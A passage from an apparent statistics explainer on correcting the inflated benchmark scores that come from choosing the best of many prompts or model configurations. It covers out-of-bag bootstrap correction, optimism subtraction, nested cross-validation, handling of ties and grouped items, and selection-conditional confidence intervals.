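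This is the right calculation for checking whether tuning improved a model over its own default prompt, since the default is often about as similar to the tuned prompts as they are to each other. A different model will probably be less similar to the tuned configurations. If its correlation with them is 0.5 and their correlation with each other is 0.8, the false-win rate for 50 configurations is about 15%.

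Leaderboards often rank models without a significance test, which makes false wins far more common. If 51 configurations are equally good and equally correlated, each is equally likely to score highest, so a model with 50 of them will outscore a rival with one about 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues simulated two equally good systems, one reporting the best of 50 configurations and the other the best of three. The first scored higher in 94% of trials, matching the 50/53 expected by symmetry. When the systems were tested on separate sets of items, chance differences between the sets made the outcome less predictable, but the best of 100 still outscored the best of five 88% of the time.

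Differences in effort this large do occur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private models there before releasing Llama 4, and that some developers could choose which results to publish. These were different models, not configurations of one model, but picking the highest of 27 scores inflates the reported score in the same way.

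The same apparent gain can be real or illusory depending on how many candidates produced it. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran two automatic tuners on a set of mathematics problems with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each tuner reported a gain of 6.0 points over its starting point on the items used for choosing:

- SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions, made 20 evaluations on 50 items. In simulations where no candidate was truly better, the best of 20 typically gained 6.2 points. On fresh items, the real gain was 0.4 points.
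- GEPA, which rewrites prompts, fully evaluated three candidates on 100 items. The best of three gained more than 4.9 points in only 5% of the simulations. On fresh items, the gain was 4.4 points.

The simulations treated successive candidates as independent, so they are only a rough guide.

It is harder to say how often selection reverses real comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared tuned and default settings for 11 models in 176 combinations of model, subject, tuner and budget. In 109 of them, the winner's score correctly indicated whether tuning had helped. But their reference for a tuned model was a nearly equal-weighted average over the shortlisted configurations, so the best configuration could truly exceed it. When they judged each method against its own target, the winner's score was right in 165 combinations. That second check treated the observed score table as the truth, so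 it could not detect chance errors in the table.

Giving both models the same number of tries removes the false lead only if their configurations are equally varied and equally close in true score. Suppose each model has 50 configurations with equal true scores on the 500-item benchmark, but the correlation between configurations' scores is 0.5 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. The first model will then lead by 1.3 points on average, even if the two models are equally good.

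## How does a bootstrap that repeats the choice work?

A fixed-winner interval is wrong because it uses only one column of the score matrix. A re-selection bootstrap uses every column and picks a new winner in each resample, so it also measures the luck involved in choosing. Tsamardinos and colleagues developed a version called Bootstrap Bias Correction (BBC) for choosing among machine-learning models. It is easy to apply to benchmarks because it needs only a score matrix.

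### The procedure

For a score matrix with N items, the steps are:

1. Draw N items at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and keep each item's whole row of results.
2. Average each column over the drawn items, and pick the configuration with the highest average.
3. Score that configuration on the out-of-bag items, which are the ones the draw happened to miss.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, typically 1,000.
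5. Report the mean of the out-of-bag scores as the corrected score, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

With 500 items, the chance that a given item is never picked in 500 draws is (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 37%, so a typical resample leaves out about 184 items. Every step uses saved results, so the evaluator doesn't have to run the model again.

Step 2 should use the same selection rule the evaluator used. For example, an evaluator who chose the cheapest configuration within one point of the top score should do the same in every resample. If each configuration attempted each item several times, each resample should include either all the attempts at an item or none of them. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the same advice for repeated predictions, because a case that is hard to predict once tends to be hard every time.

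### One resample by hand

Suppose an evaluator tries configurations X, Y and Z on eight items. X gets six right (75%), Y gets five (62.5%) and Z gets four (50%), so X wins. In one resample, the eight random draws are items 3, 6, 1, 3, 7, 4, 6 and 1.

| Item | X | Y | Z | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
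| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Items 1, 3 and 6 count twice. On the drawn items, X scores 4 out of 8, Y scores 7 and Z scores 3, so Y wins this resample with 87.5%. Of the three items not drawn (2, 5 and 8), Y got only item 5 right, so this resample contributes a score of 33.3%.

A drop is typical, but the drop from 87.5% to 33.3% is so large because there are only eight items. Y won because the draw repeated items 3 and 6, which Y gets right and X gets wrong, and neither is among the three items used to score Y.

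In other resamples X or Z will win, and their out-of-bag scores will go into the mean. The evaluator still reports X as the best configuration, but the corrected score averages over every configuration the search might have picked, so it estimates the search average, not X's true score. If X had won every resample, the mean would approach X's ordinary observed score as the number of resamples grew, and there would be no correction.

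### Why the out-of-bag score removes the bias

The bootstrap chooses the winner using the drawn items and scores it on the rest. If items are independent, a configuration's luck on the drawn items does not help predict its results on the others, so its out-of-bag score equals its true score on average, even if it won by luck.

A choice based on a resample is noisier than a choice based on the whole benchmark. In the running example, observed scores scatter around the true ones with a standard error of 2.2 points, and resampled scores scatter around the observed ones by about the same amount. Variances of independent errors add, so the total variance doubles, as it would with a benchmark half the size. The mean out-of-bag score is therefore right on average for a search that chooses on 250 items, but the real search chose on 500.

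If the configurations are tied, this makes no difference, because a noisier choice still gives an equally good configuration. Otherwise it makes the estimate slightly low. In the earlier example with true accuracies of 62%, 60% and 58%, the search average was 61.3% and the reported score averaged 62.6%. The mean out-of-bag score averages 61.0%, so an overestimate of 1.3 points becomes an underestimate of 0.3 points. *Bootstrap bias correction for the performance of the cross-validation procedure*, the documentation of an R implementation, also states that the corrected figure usually falls below the true performance, though by less than the uncorrected figure exceeds it.

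The percentile interval is also too wide, because each out-of-bag score comes from about 184 items instead of 500. If a share f of the items is out of the bag, the variance of a configuration's out-of-bag score around its full score is (1 − f)/f times the full score's squared standard error. That factor is 1.72 when f = 0.368, so the out-of-bag scores spread 1.31 times as widely as they should. Even for a single configuration, where there is no choice to correct for, the 95% interval extends 5.6 points on either side instead of 4.3 and has about 99% coverage.

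### Why percentiles of the highest resampled scores fail

A bootstrap can repeat the choice and still give a worse interval than ignoring the choice would. This happens when it picks a winner in each resample, records that winner's score on the drawn items and takes percentiles of those scores.

Chance inflates the winning score in a resample twice, first through which items are in the benchmark and then through which of them the resample repeats. Resampling doubles the variance of the scores, which multiplies the inflation by √2 if the configurations are independent and have the same true accuracy. With 50 such configurations at a true accuracy of 60%, the observed winner averages 64.9% and the winners of the resamples average 67.0%.

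We can calculate how often the shortcut's interval contains the true score. For one configuration, the proportion of resampled scores below its true score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The highest of K resampled scores is below the true score only if all K are, so the proportion for the maximum is the product of K such random numbers. The shortcut's 95% interval contains the true score when this product is between 0.025 and 0.975.

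| Tied, independent configurations | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the fixed-winner interval | 95% | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| Coverage of percentiles of the resampled maxima | 95% | 88% | 31% | 0.5% |

Karim's uncorrected bootstrap, which did badly in the comorbidity tests, used this shortcut. It failed partly because the models were fitted on the same patients, but the calculation shows that the shortcut also fails without fitting.

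### Subtracting the optimism

Another approach keeps the scores on the drawn items but estimates how inflated they are. Xu and colleagues and Karim both use it. In each resample, the evaluator takes the winner's score on the drawn items and subtracts the same configuration's score on the full benchmark. The difference is the optimism of that resample. The corrected score is

m(w) − average over resamples of [m_b(w_b) − m(w_b)]

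where w is the winner on the full benchmark, w_b is the winner in resample b, m is a score on the full benchmark and m_b is a score on the items drawn in resample b. In the hand-worked resample, Y scored 87.5% on the drawn items and 62.5% on all eight, so the optimism is 25 points.

Berman and colleagues use this correction when the target is the winner's true score. When the target is the best candidate's true score, they instead subtract the original winner's full-benchmark score, which gives 87.5 − 75, or 12.5 points. The two corrections differ by X's lead over Y on the full benchmark, also 12.5 points, and this lead is the resampling counterpart of regret.

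When configurations are tied, subtracting the optimism removes only about 71% of the bias. A resampled winner's total inflation is √2 times the bias. Half of that inflation comes from luck on the original benchmark and half from luck in the resampling, but the optimism includes only the resampling half, which is √2/2, or 71%, of the bias. Xu and colleagues found a similar reduction of 67% when they simulated SWE-bench Verified, where a standard bootstrap cut the winner's bias from 1.41 points to 0.46. They prefer to draw fewer items in each resample, for reasons covered in the next section.

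The table compares the average results of these methods in two cases, both with 500 items and independent errors.

| | 50 tied configurations | True accuracies of 62%, 60% and 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Search average (the target) | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| Winner's observed score | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| Mean of the highest resampled scores | 67.0% | 63.1% |
| Observed score minus optimism | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| Mean out-of-bag score | 60.0% | 61.0% |

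The out-of-bag method does better when configurations are tied. When the gaps between them are modest, the two methods are about equally good, since one errs slightly upwards and the other slightly downwards.

Karim centres the interval on the corrected score and sets its width from the spread of the resampled winners' scores. The interval's coverage stayed close to nominal in the comorbidity tests. Berman and colleagues instead repeat the whole correction inside a second layer of resampling, which takes much more computation.

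### Nested cross-validation

Models that learn from data need testing on data they have not seen, but small datasets leave little to spare for this. Nested cross-validation addresses that problem, and Tsamardinos and colleagues wanted a replacement that needs less computation.

Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into V parts, called folds. The analyst trains a model on all the folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. For K configurations, this means training V × K models, then training the winner once more on all the data. The winner's cross-validated score has selection bias, like any other best-of-many score.

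Nested cross-validation treats the choice of configuration as part of the training. The analyst sets one fold aside, runs the entire search on the other folds, including its own round of cross-validation, and tests the winner on the fold set aside. Repeating this for every fold and averaging the results gives a score that is nearly free of selection bias. With V folds and K configurations, each of the V rounds trains (V − 1)K + 1 models, and adding the original search brings the total to V²K + V + 1. With 10 folds and 610 configurations, that is 61,011 models, compared with 6,101 for ordinary cross-validation.

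### The Tibshirani and Tibshirani correction

*A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) proposes a correction that needs no extra models. In each fold, the analyst compares the overall winner's score with the best score any configuration achieved in that fold. The average gap across folds estimates the selection bias.

They illustrated it with gene-expression data from 128 tissue samples, some healthy and some from tumours. The best configuration had a cross-validated error rate of 4.7%, and the correction raised this to 7.4%. Its error rate on the held-out half of the samples was about 8%. Over 100 random splits, the corrected error rate averaged 7.3% and the test error averaged 7.8%.

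The correction is flawed because a fold is much smaller than the whole dataset, so the best score within a fold depends much more on luck. For tied, independent configurations and V folds, the correction is √V − 1 times the true bias. This is exactly right with four folds, but with ten it is 2.2 times the true bias. An evaluator who split the 500-item benchmark into ten folds and tried 50 tied configurations would subtract about 10.7 points to remove a bias of 4.9.

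Tsamardinos and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each fold is a single item. With many configurations, at least one will probably get any given item right. The correction then equals the winner's error rate, and adding it turns an error rate of 70% into an impossible 140%.

Over-correction also appeared in Tibshirani and Tibshirani's own simulations. One used 40 observations with no signal to learn, so the true error rate was 50%. A nearest-neighbour classifier had a best cross-validated error rate of 43.0%, which the correction raised to 57.7% with ten folds and 52.4% with five. Those corrections are 2.1 and 1.3 times the true bias, close to the 2.2 and 1.2 that the formula predicts. Some other classifiers showed little or no over-correction.

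Tibshirani and Tibshirani also described a bootstrap that repeats the choice in every resample, but they considered it computationally demanding because it meant repeating the cross-validation at least 100 times. Tsamardinos and colleagues avoided this computation by resampling the table of existing predictions instead of the original data, so no model needs retraining.

This saving matters less for language models. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* explains, changing a prompt does not retrain the model, so a prompt normally gives the same answer to an item whichever fold the item is in. Nested cross-validation can then also be computed from the saved score matrix, without running the model again.

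### The 2018 tests

Tsamardinos and colleagues first tested BBC on simulated tables of right and wrong predictions, with 20 to 1,000 items and 50 to 2,000 configurations. They drew each configuration's true accuracy at random, around an average of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. This made 196 settings, each of which they simulated 500 times. For an average accuracy of 60%, they found:

| Method | Error in the winner's estimated accuracy |
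|---|---|
| No correction | Too high in every setting, by up to 17 points |
| Tibshirani and Tibshirani | Too high with 20 or 40 items, too low with 60 or more |
| Nested cross-validation | Almost none |
| BBC | Slightly too low, by 1.3 points more than nested cross-validation on average and 3.4 points more at worst |

BBC did worst with 20 items, and its error shrank quickly as items were added. Results for the other average accuracies were similar. The true accuracies in these simulations had standard deviations of 4 to 12 points, much more than one would expect among rewordings of a good prompt. The simulations are therefore good evidence about configurations that vary widely in accuracy, but weaker evidence about ones that nearly tie.

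Tsamardinos and colleagues then used nine datasets from data-science competitions. They set aside 70% of each dataset to establish true performance and drew 1,060 samples of 20 to 500 cases from the rest. They searched 610 configurations on each sample, training more than 135 million models in total. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

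Uncorrected scores were too high on samples of up to 100 cases, and the bias approached zero as samples grew. Nested cross-validation and BBC both had low bias at every sample size. BBC's estimates were usually too low, with exceptions on two datasets.

BBC's intervals were too wide with 20 cases and better calibrated, though still cautious, with 100. With 500 cases they were no longer cautious, because the true performance was usually above the top of the interval on the two datasets where BBC underestimated performance most. One possible reason is that cross-validation scores models trained on only 90% of the data, while the final model is trained on all of it. This particular error would not arise with prompts.

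Resampling can also save work during a search. In a variant of BBC, Tsamardinos and colleagues dropped a configuration as soon as it did worse than the current leader in more than 99% of resamples. On samples of 500 cases, this typically cut the number of models to between a fifth and a half of the original, and the chosen model's performance fell by at most 1.4%. On samples of 100 or fewer, they often dropped configurations based on ten or fewer predictions, and performance fell by as much as 9%.

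### The 2024 comparison

Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, compared nine methods and variants for building intervals, with a fixed-winner bootstrap as a baseline. AutoML software automatically searches for a good machine-learning model. They drew 100 random samples from each of 11 real datasets and searched 766 configurations on each sample. The samples had 50 cases for five of the datasets and 500 for the other six. They also ran simulations with 100 or 500 configurations.

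All the intervals were one-sided, giving only a lower limit for the AUC. The lower limit of a 95% interval should be below the winner's true AUC 95% of the time. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage across datasets or simulated settings.

| Method | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 92% to 100% | 97% to 100% |
| BBC, resampling folds | 90% to 99% | 92% to 100% |
| Fixed-winner bootstrap | 28% to 90% | 42% to 79% |

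With 100 samples per dataset, an observed coverage of 92% is compatible with a true coverage of 95%, and none of BBC's results was significantly below 95%. High coverage in the simulations is expected, because out-of-bag percentiles make the interval too wide. For a single configuration, a one-sided interval that is 1.31 times too wide has about 98% coverage.

The baseline fixed-winner bootstrap covered the true AUC 28% to 44% of the time with 50 cases and 59% to 90% of the time with 500. BBC kept its coverage with 50 cases, but on three of those five datasets its lower limit was on average about 0.2 below the true AUC, which is a large gap when guessing scores 0.5. With 500 cases the gap was between 0.02 and 0.06.

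The new variant averages each configuration's results within each fold, then resamples whole folds instead of single items. With 500 items in ten folds, each resample handles 10 rows instead of 500. Paraschakis and colleagues found it to be 10 to 100 times faster than BBC, with similar coverage.

### Who has tested it independently?

Three of the four people who wrote the 2024 comparison, including Tsamardinos, worked for JADBio, a company that sells AutoML software. *Just Add Data*, the company's paper about its product, says the software applies BBC to every performance figure it reports unless it specifies otherwise. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the method doing well, but the code for the 2018 simulations and the 2024 comparison is public, so others can check the results.

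In his thesis, *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance*, Pascal Rink found that BBC and nested cross-validation may fail to track conditional performance, which is how well the analyst's final model will perform. This fits how BBC works, since many of the out-of-bag scores can come from configurations other than the one reported.

Rink and Brannath proposed a rival method, multiplicity-adjusted bootstrap tilting, in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022), so Rink has a stake in it. A later section covers this method. Paraschakis and colleagues included it in their comparison. On real data, the coverage of bootstrap tilting was 91% to 100% with 500 cases, but only 19% to 94% with 50.

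The thesis and the 2024 comparison do not necessarily conflict. Paraschakis and colleagues checked each interval against the performance of the model that had won, and BBC's intervals usually contained it. But a wide interval can contain that performance even if its centre doesn't follow the differences in performance between one winner and the next.

Experiments by Karim and by Xu and colleagues, which come from outside this dispute, support repeating the choice, but they tested the version that subtracts optimism. Most of the evidence for out-of-bag intervals comes from the 2018 and 2024 tests, which used conventional classifiers and no language models.

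## When does repeating the choice go wrong?

A re-selection bootstrap treats the observed scores as true scores, the columns of the score matrix as the only configurations anyone would have tried, and the rows as independent draws. When one of these assumptions fails, the correction can be too small, or the interval can be for a different quantity from the one the evaluator wanted to estimate.

### Ties between configurations

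Two configurations with the same true score will usually get different observed scores, and on 500 items the gap is often two or three points. The bootstrap treats this accidental gap as a true difference, so its resamples simulate choosing between a better configuration and a worse one. Luck affects that choice less than it affects a choice between two equally good configurations.

When two independent configurations in the running example have the same true score, the higher observed score exceeds it by 1.2 points on average. The bootstrap's estimate of this excess is the average highest resampled score minus the highest observed score. If the observed scores are equal, the estimate is the correct 1.2 points. If they are 3 points apart, the estimate is only 0.3, and over all gaps it averages 0.5. Adding items doesn't help, because the accidental gap shrinks at the same rate as the noise.

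*Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2014) proves a general version of this result. If the estimates are normally distributed in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap reproduces the distribution of a function of them only when the function has no kink at the true values. The maximum of two scores has a kink where they are equal, because raising either score from that point raises the maximum, but lowering just one leaves it unchanged.

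The failure can also make coverage too high. In *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap*, Andrews (1997) considered an average that cannot be negative, so any negative estimate becomes zero, which creates the same kind of kink. When the true average was zero, both of the bootstrap percentile intervals that Andrews examined covered it too often. Later writers usually cite *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (Andrews, 2000) for this problem.

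Ties do not bias the mean out-of-bag score, but when they occur, the version that subtracts optimism removes only about 71% of the bias. Karim leaves open how much ties harm that version, since it only shifts the interval and does not need the maximum's full distribution.

Karim's simulations suggest that the harm is modest. With equally good candidates, the bias left by the standard correction rose from 0.006 for one candidate to 0.052 for 100, so choosing added 0.046. Repeating the choice reduced the bias to 0.020, which removed 70% of the added bias, almost exactly the share calculated for ties. The remaining bias is about 0.6 standard errors, which would lower a 95% interval's coverage to about 90%, and Karim measured 91%.

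The same fraction appears when analysts fit a model to data. If the predictors contain almost no information, every set of weights ranks new patients about equally badly, so fitting the model amounts to choosing among tied candidates. In *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, Park and Lee (2026) proved that the standard optimism correction leaves about 29% of the excess AUC in the limit of a weak signal and a small ratio of predictors to patients. Drawing more resamples does not reduce the remaining bias.

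### Remedies for ties

One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer items in each resample than the benchmark contains. If each resample has 50 items instead of 500, the resampling noise is about three times as large, so an accidental gap of two or three points between configurations hardly affects which one wins. The resampled choice is then more like a choice among equally good configurations. The optimism is also larger, so the evaluator multiplies it by √(m/N), where m is the number of items drawn and N is the number in the benchmark, to bring it back to the scale of the full benchmark.

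For tied, independent configurations, the share of the bias that this removes is

1/√(1 + m/N)

which is 71% when m = N and 95% when m is a tenth of N. But small resamples also hide real gaps. The table shows the average correction, in percentage points, for the two cases used earlier.

| Items drawn | 50 tied configurations (bias 4.9) | True accuracies of 62%, 60% and 58% (bias 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
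| 500 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 250 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 125 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Drawing m = 50 items works well for the 50 tied configurations but subtracts 0.4 points too much for the three unequal ones. Drawing 250 gives the right correction for the unequal configurations but leaves almost a point of bias for the tied ones. No single m suits both cases, and the evaluator doesn't know which one applies.

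Studies of other problems with ties also found limits to using smaller resamples. *Tie-respecting bootstrap methods for estimating distributions of sets and functions of eigenvalues* (2009) reports that drawing fewer observations improved coverage when there were ties, but the results depended heavily on the number drawn, m, and coverage was poor even at the best m. In *Invalidity of the bootstrap and the m out of n bootstrap*, Andrews and Han (2009) studied intervals for quantities known only through inequalities. They used two very simple models to show that neither bootstrap is valid in general when an analyst takes the ends of the interval directly from the resamples. Xu and colleagues' preference for smaller resamples is therefore reasonable for reducing bias, but it does not guarantee 95% coverage.

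Fang and Santos describe a second remedy, which treats two configurations as tied when their scores differ by less than a set threshold. For a tie, the bootstrap ignores the observed gap and uses the larger of the two resampling errors. Otherwise it uses only the leader's error. The threshold has to shrink as the benchmark grows, but more slowly than the standard error, so that it eventually separates real gaps from those due to chance. With a threshold of 5 points in the running example, the method would treat two independent configurations with equal true scores as tied about 89% of the time.

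The threshold method will sometimes treat a real gap as a tie and correct too much. That error is safe for some purposes, such as testing whether the best candidate's true score exceeds a danger threshold. Fang and Santos's results imply that, in large samples, near ties will not raise that test's false alarm rate above its nominal level.

A third remedy removes the kink by giving every configuration a weight that rises smoothly with its score, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, which a later section covers. The resulting interval describes a weighted mixture of configurations, so it may not suit an evaluator who will deploy only one.

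### An interval for a different target

A re-selection bootstrap estimates the search average, so its interval can miss the true score of the configuration that won. The two quantities differ when several configurations with different true scores each have a reasonable chance of winning. They are equal if all the configurations have the same true score, and practically equal if one configuration is so much better that it nearly always wins.

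With two independent configurations on 500 items, the typical difference between the winner's true score and the search average is largest, at about 1.2 points or roughly half a standard error, when the true gap between the configurations is about 4 points. At that gap, the better configuration wins 90% of the time, and its true score is only 0.4 points above the search average. In the other 10% of searches, the winner's true score is 3.6 points below the search average.

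Karim found that, in the comorbidity simulations, an interval designed for the average over repeated searches covered the reported winner's true concordance about as well as one designed for that winner. This was because the winner's true concordance had a standard deviation of at most 0.02 across repetitions, which was small compared with the width of the intervals.

In other settings, using an interval for the wrong target can be very misleading. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) compares intervals for the performance of the final model an analyst built with intervals for the average performance over repeated attempts at building one. It tests them on several measures, including the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate.

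A logistic model without penalties always has a calibration slope of 1 on its own training data. As a result, the corrected slope hardly changes from one resample to the next, and a bootstrap that recalculates it in each resample gives a very narrow interval. The true slope of the analyst's final model varies much more. Coverage generally fell as the simulated samples grew, and in the largest samples these narrow intervals covered the final model's calibration measures only about 15% to 20% of the time. An interval designed for the final model covered its slope and intercept 93% to 96% of the time.

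Takano and colleagues also computed both intervals for a model with 17 predictors, using data from 2,188 heart-attack patients. Both intervals for the calibration slope came from the same corrected estimate. The narrow one ran from 0.88 to 0.92, which seems to show that the model's predictions were too extreme. The interval for the final model ran from 0.76 to 1.05, which is compatible with perfect calibration.

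The mismatch mattered much less for AUC and two measures of prediction error, especially in larger samples. Benchmark accuracy is probably closer to these measures, because configurations don't have to reach a particular accuracy on the items used to choose them. For accuracy, the mismatch is therefore more likely to cause occasional large misses, when a weaker configuration is chosen, than a general collapse in coverage.

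Takano and colleagues build an interval for the final model by repeating the whole analysis on each resample. They build a model on the resample, correct its score, and measure how far the corrected score is from that model's performance on the original data. They use these errors to estimate how wrong the original corrected score might be. The full method needs a second layer of resampling, and their simulations used 100 inner resamples for each of 1,000 outer ones.

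An approximation that takes less computation uses only one layer of resampling. Applied to a score matrix, it would subtract each resample's optimism from the reported winner's score and take percentiles of the results. The resample worked by hand earlier would contribute 75 − 25, or 50%. But the supporting theory assumes that performance changes smoothly with the data, and picking a single winner among near ties violates that assumption.

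### The extra width of out-of-bag intervals

Out-of-bag scores spread about 1.31 times as widely as they should. This figure comes from the calculation in the last section, not from a published test. For a large benchmark it equals √(e − 1), where e is about 2.718, because a resample leaves out about 1/e of the items.

The excess can be greater when many configurations are tied. The mean out-of-bag score then averages over different winners, so it usually varies less from one benchmark to the next than a single configuration's score does. But each out-of-bag score still comes from only about 184 items, and these scores spread at least as widely as before. This may have added to the high coverage Paraschakis and colleagues found in their simulations.

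An evaluator could correct the width for a single configuration by dividing each endpoint's distance from the mean by 1.31. But the extra width is useful if the interval is meant to cover the particular winner. In the example with a 4-point gap, combining the 1.2-point difference between targets with the 2.2-point standard error gives about 2.5 points, if the two are roughly independent. The out-of-bag interval allows for a spread of 2.9 points, so on average it is wide enough to account for the difference. Paraschakis and colleagues did not test a narrower version, so an evaluator should check its coverage in simulations before using one.

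### When earlier results shape later prompts

In an adaptive search, the evaluator uses earlier results to choose which configurations to try next. Resampling the finished score matrix cannot recreate this search, because different items would have led the evaluator to write different prompts, and the matrix contains scores only for the prompts that were tried.

Suppose an evaluator looks at ten failed items and adds hints to the prompt that fix those ten but no other items. The observed score rises from 60% to 62%, while the true score stays at 60%. The prompt gets the ten items right whether a resample puts them in the bag or out of it, because the evaluator saw all ten before writing the hints. The out-of-bag score therefore averages 62%, and the bootstrap removes none of the two-point error.

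Adaptive search can inflate scores even if nobody looks at individual items. An automatic tuner might make a random edit to a prompt, keep the edit if the score rises, and then edit the new version. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 60% on every item and each edit redraws the results on 50 of the 500 items at random, the current prompt's score will be about 9 points too high after 50 edits. The best of 50 independently written prompts would score only 4.9 points too high.

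The tuner does worse because each edit builds on earlier edits that were kept partly because they scored well by chance. A bootstrap of its score matrix would correct only part of the inflation. In a resample where an early edit looked harmful, the tuner would have rejected it and gone on to edit the older prompt, but the matrix has no scores for those alternative edits.

Paraschakis and colleagues say that their method approximates a bootstrap of the whole search only if the list of configurations was fixed in advance. They say it is unclear whether and how an adaptive search introduces bias. The list can still be fixed if the evaluator drops weak configurations early. The bootstrap can apply the same rule for dropping configurations in each resample, provided the matrix contains every result the rule might need.

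For an adaptive search, a full bootstrap would rerun the search on each resample and score its winner on items that the search never saw. This is possible for an automatic tuner but takes a lot of compute. A tuner that tries 50 prompts on 500 items needs 25,000 model runs. Repeating it on 200 resamples would take more than 3 million runs, even if it ran each prompt only once on each distinct item. A person who rewrites prompts by hand can't repeat the search, because they can't forget the items they have already seen. Scoring the winner on items that nobody used during the search avoids the need to repeat it, and a later section considers what using such items requires.

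### Items that belong together

The last assumption is that the rows are independent. Benchmark rows are often related, for example when several questions are about one passage or several bugs come from one code repository. A prompt that happens to suit a passage may do well on all its questions, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five unrelated ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 passages with five questions each, and the correlation between a configuration's results on two questions about the same passage is 0.3. The standard formula multiplies the variance of the score by

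1 + (g − 1)ρ

where g is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation. Here the factor is 2.2, so the standard error at 60% accuracy rises from 2.2 points to 3.2. For 50 tied, independent configurations, the selection bias rises from 4.9 points to 7.3.

Resampling single questions does not remove much of this bias. A passage usually has some questions in the bag and others out of it, so a configuration selected because it suited the passage keeps its advantage on the out-of-bag questions. In this example, the mean out-of-bag score is still 3.3 points too high. Resampling whole passages, with all five questions in the bag or all five out of it, removes the remaining bias.

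Repeated attempts at an item also form a group, so they must stay together in a resample. Zhang and colleagues multiply each item's contribution by a random number instead of drawing items. They keep each item's results together by using the same number for every system and search budget.

Grouping affects the interval and the selection bias differently. A passage that is hard for every configuration lowers all their scores together, so the interval has to be wider but the selection bias stays the same. The bias grows only when some configurations suit a passage better than others.

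The right group also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator who uses the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified to estimate performance on new repositories should resample whole repositories. If the claim is only about new tasks from the same 12, the evaluator should keep every repository and resample tasks within each one. The same choice applies to subjects in many knowledge tests, and a later section looks at resampling whole subjects in a leaderboard audit.

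Resampling whole repositories is unreliable when there are only 12. Each resample leaves out about four of them, and the score can change a lot depending on whether a large repository is included. Even with equally sized repositories and no selection among configurations, the bootstrap standard error would be about 4% too small on average, and a 95% interval should extend about 2.2 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. More tasks from the same repositories would not solve this, because the uncertainty about new repositories depends mainly on how many repositories the benchmark includes.

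## What do intervals that condition on the choice offer?

A re-selection bootstrap estimates the search average, but someone about to deploy configuration B needs B's own true score. Two other kinds of interval are meant to cover that score. A selection-conditional interval uses the distribution of B's measured score given that B won. A simultaneous interval is wide enough to cover every configuration's true score at once, so it covers the winner's whichever configuration wins.

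### Two configurations

Suppose two configurations score 62% and 61%, with independent standard errors of 2 points. If the winner had scored below 61%, the other configuration would have won, and nobody would be calculating an interval for this one. Given the rival's score, the winning score therefore follows a truncated normal distribution: the usual bell curve with everything below 61% removed. If the winner's true score is μ, the chance of a winning score of at least x is

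P(score ≥ x, given score > ℓ) = [1 − Φ((x − μ)/s)] / [1 − Φ((ℓ − μ)/s)]

where ℓ is the rival's score, s is the standard error and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z.

The 95% interval contains the values of μ for which the observed 62% would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. At the lower end, the chance of scoring at least 62%, given that the configuration was chosen, is 2.5%, and at the upper end it is 97.5%. The interval runs from 47.0% to 65.6%, whereas the fixed-winner interval runs from 58.1% to 65.9%.

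The interval includes 47% because the calculation takes the win as given. A configuration with that true score would beat 61% only about once in a trillion tries, but the calculation ignores how unlikely the win was. It uses only the probability that a configuration that had passed 61% would also reach 62%, which is 2.5% at μ = 47%.

The interval is long because the two scores are so close. Far above its mean, a normal curve falls off almost exponentially, and the lower end of the interval is roughly

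3.7 × s² / (x − ℓ)

below the rival's score. Halving the winner's lead doubles this distance. The table shows the effect for a winner that scored 62%.

| Winner's lead | Selection-conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | below 0% to 64.1% |
| 1 point | 47.0% to 65.6% |
| 2 points | 54.1% to 65.9% |
| 4 points | 57.3% to 65.9% |
| 7 points | 58.0% to 65.9% |

With a lead of 7 points, the interval is practically the same as one that ignores the choice. Tiny leads produce very long intervals, and they are common enough that the average length over repeated searches is infinite. Neufeld and colleagues credit this result to Kivaranovic and Leeb.

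These intervals are tighter when the configurations are tested on the same items, because their errors are then correlated. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) gives a general formula that allows for this correlation. (This is a different Andrews from the one who studied bootstrap failures.) If the two standard errors are equal and the correlation is r, the winner's lead has the same effect as a lead 1/(1 − r) times as large with independent errors. At r = 0.8, a lead of 1 point counts as 5, and the interval for the winner above runs from 57.7% to 65.9%. The winner could have scored several points lower and still won, because the rival's score would mostly have fallen too. With more than two configurations, all equally correlated, only the lead over the runner-up matters.

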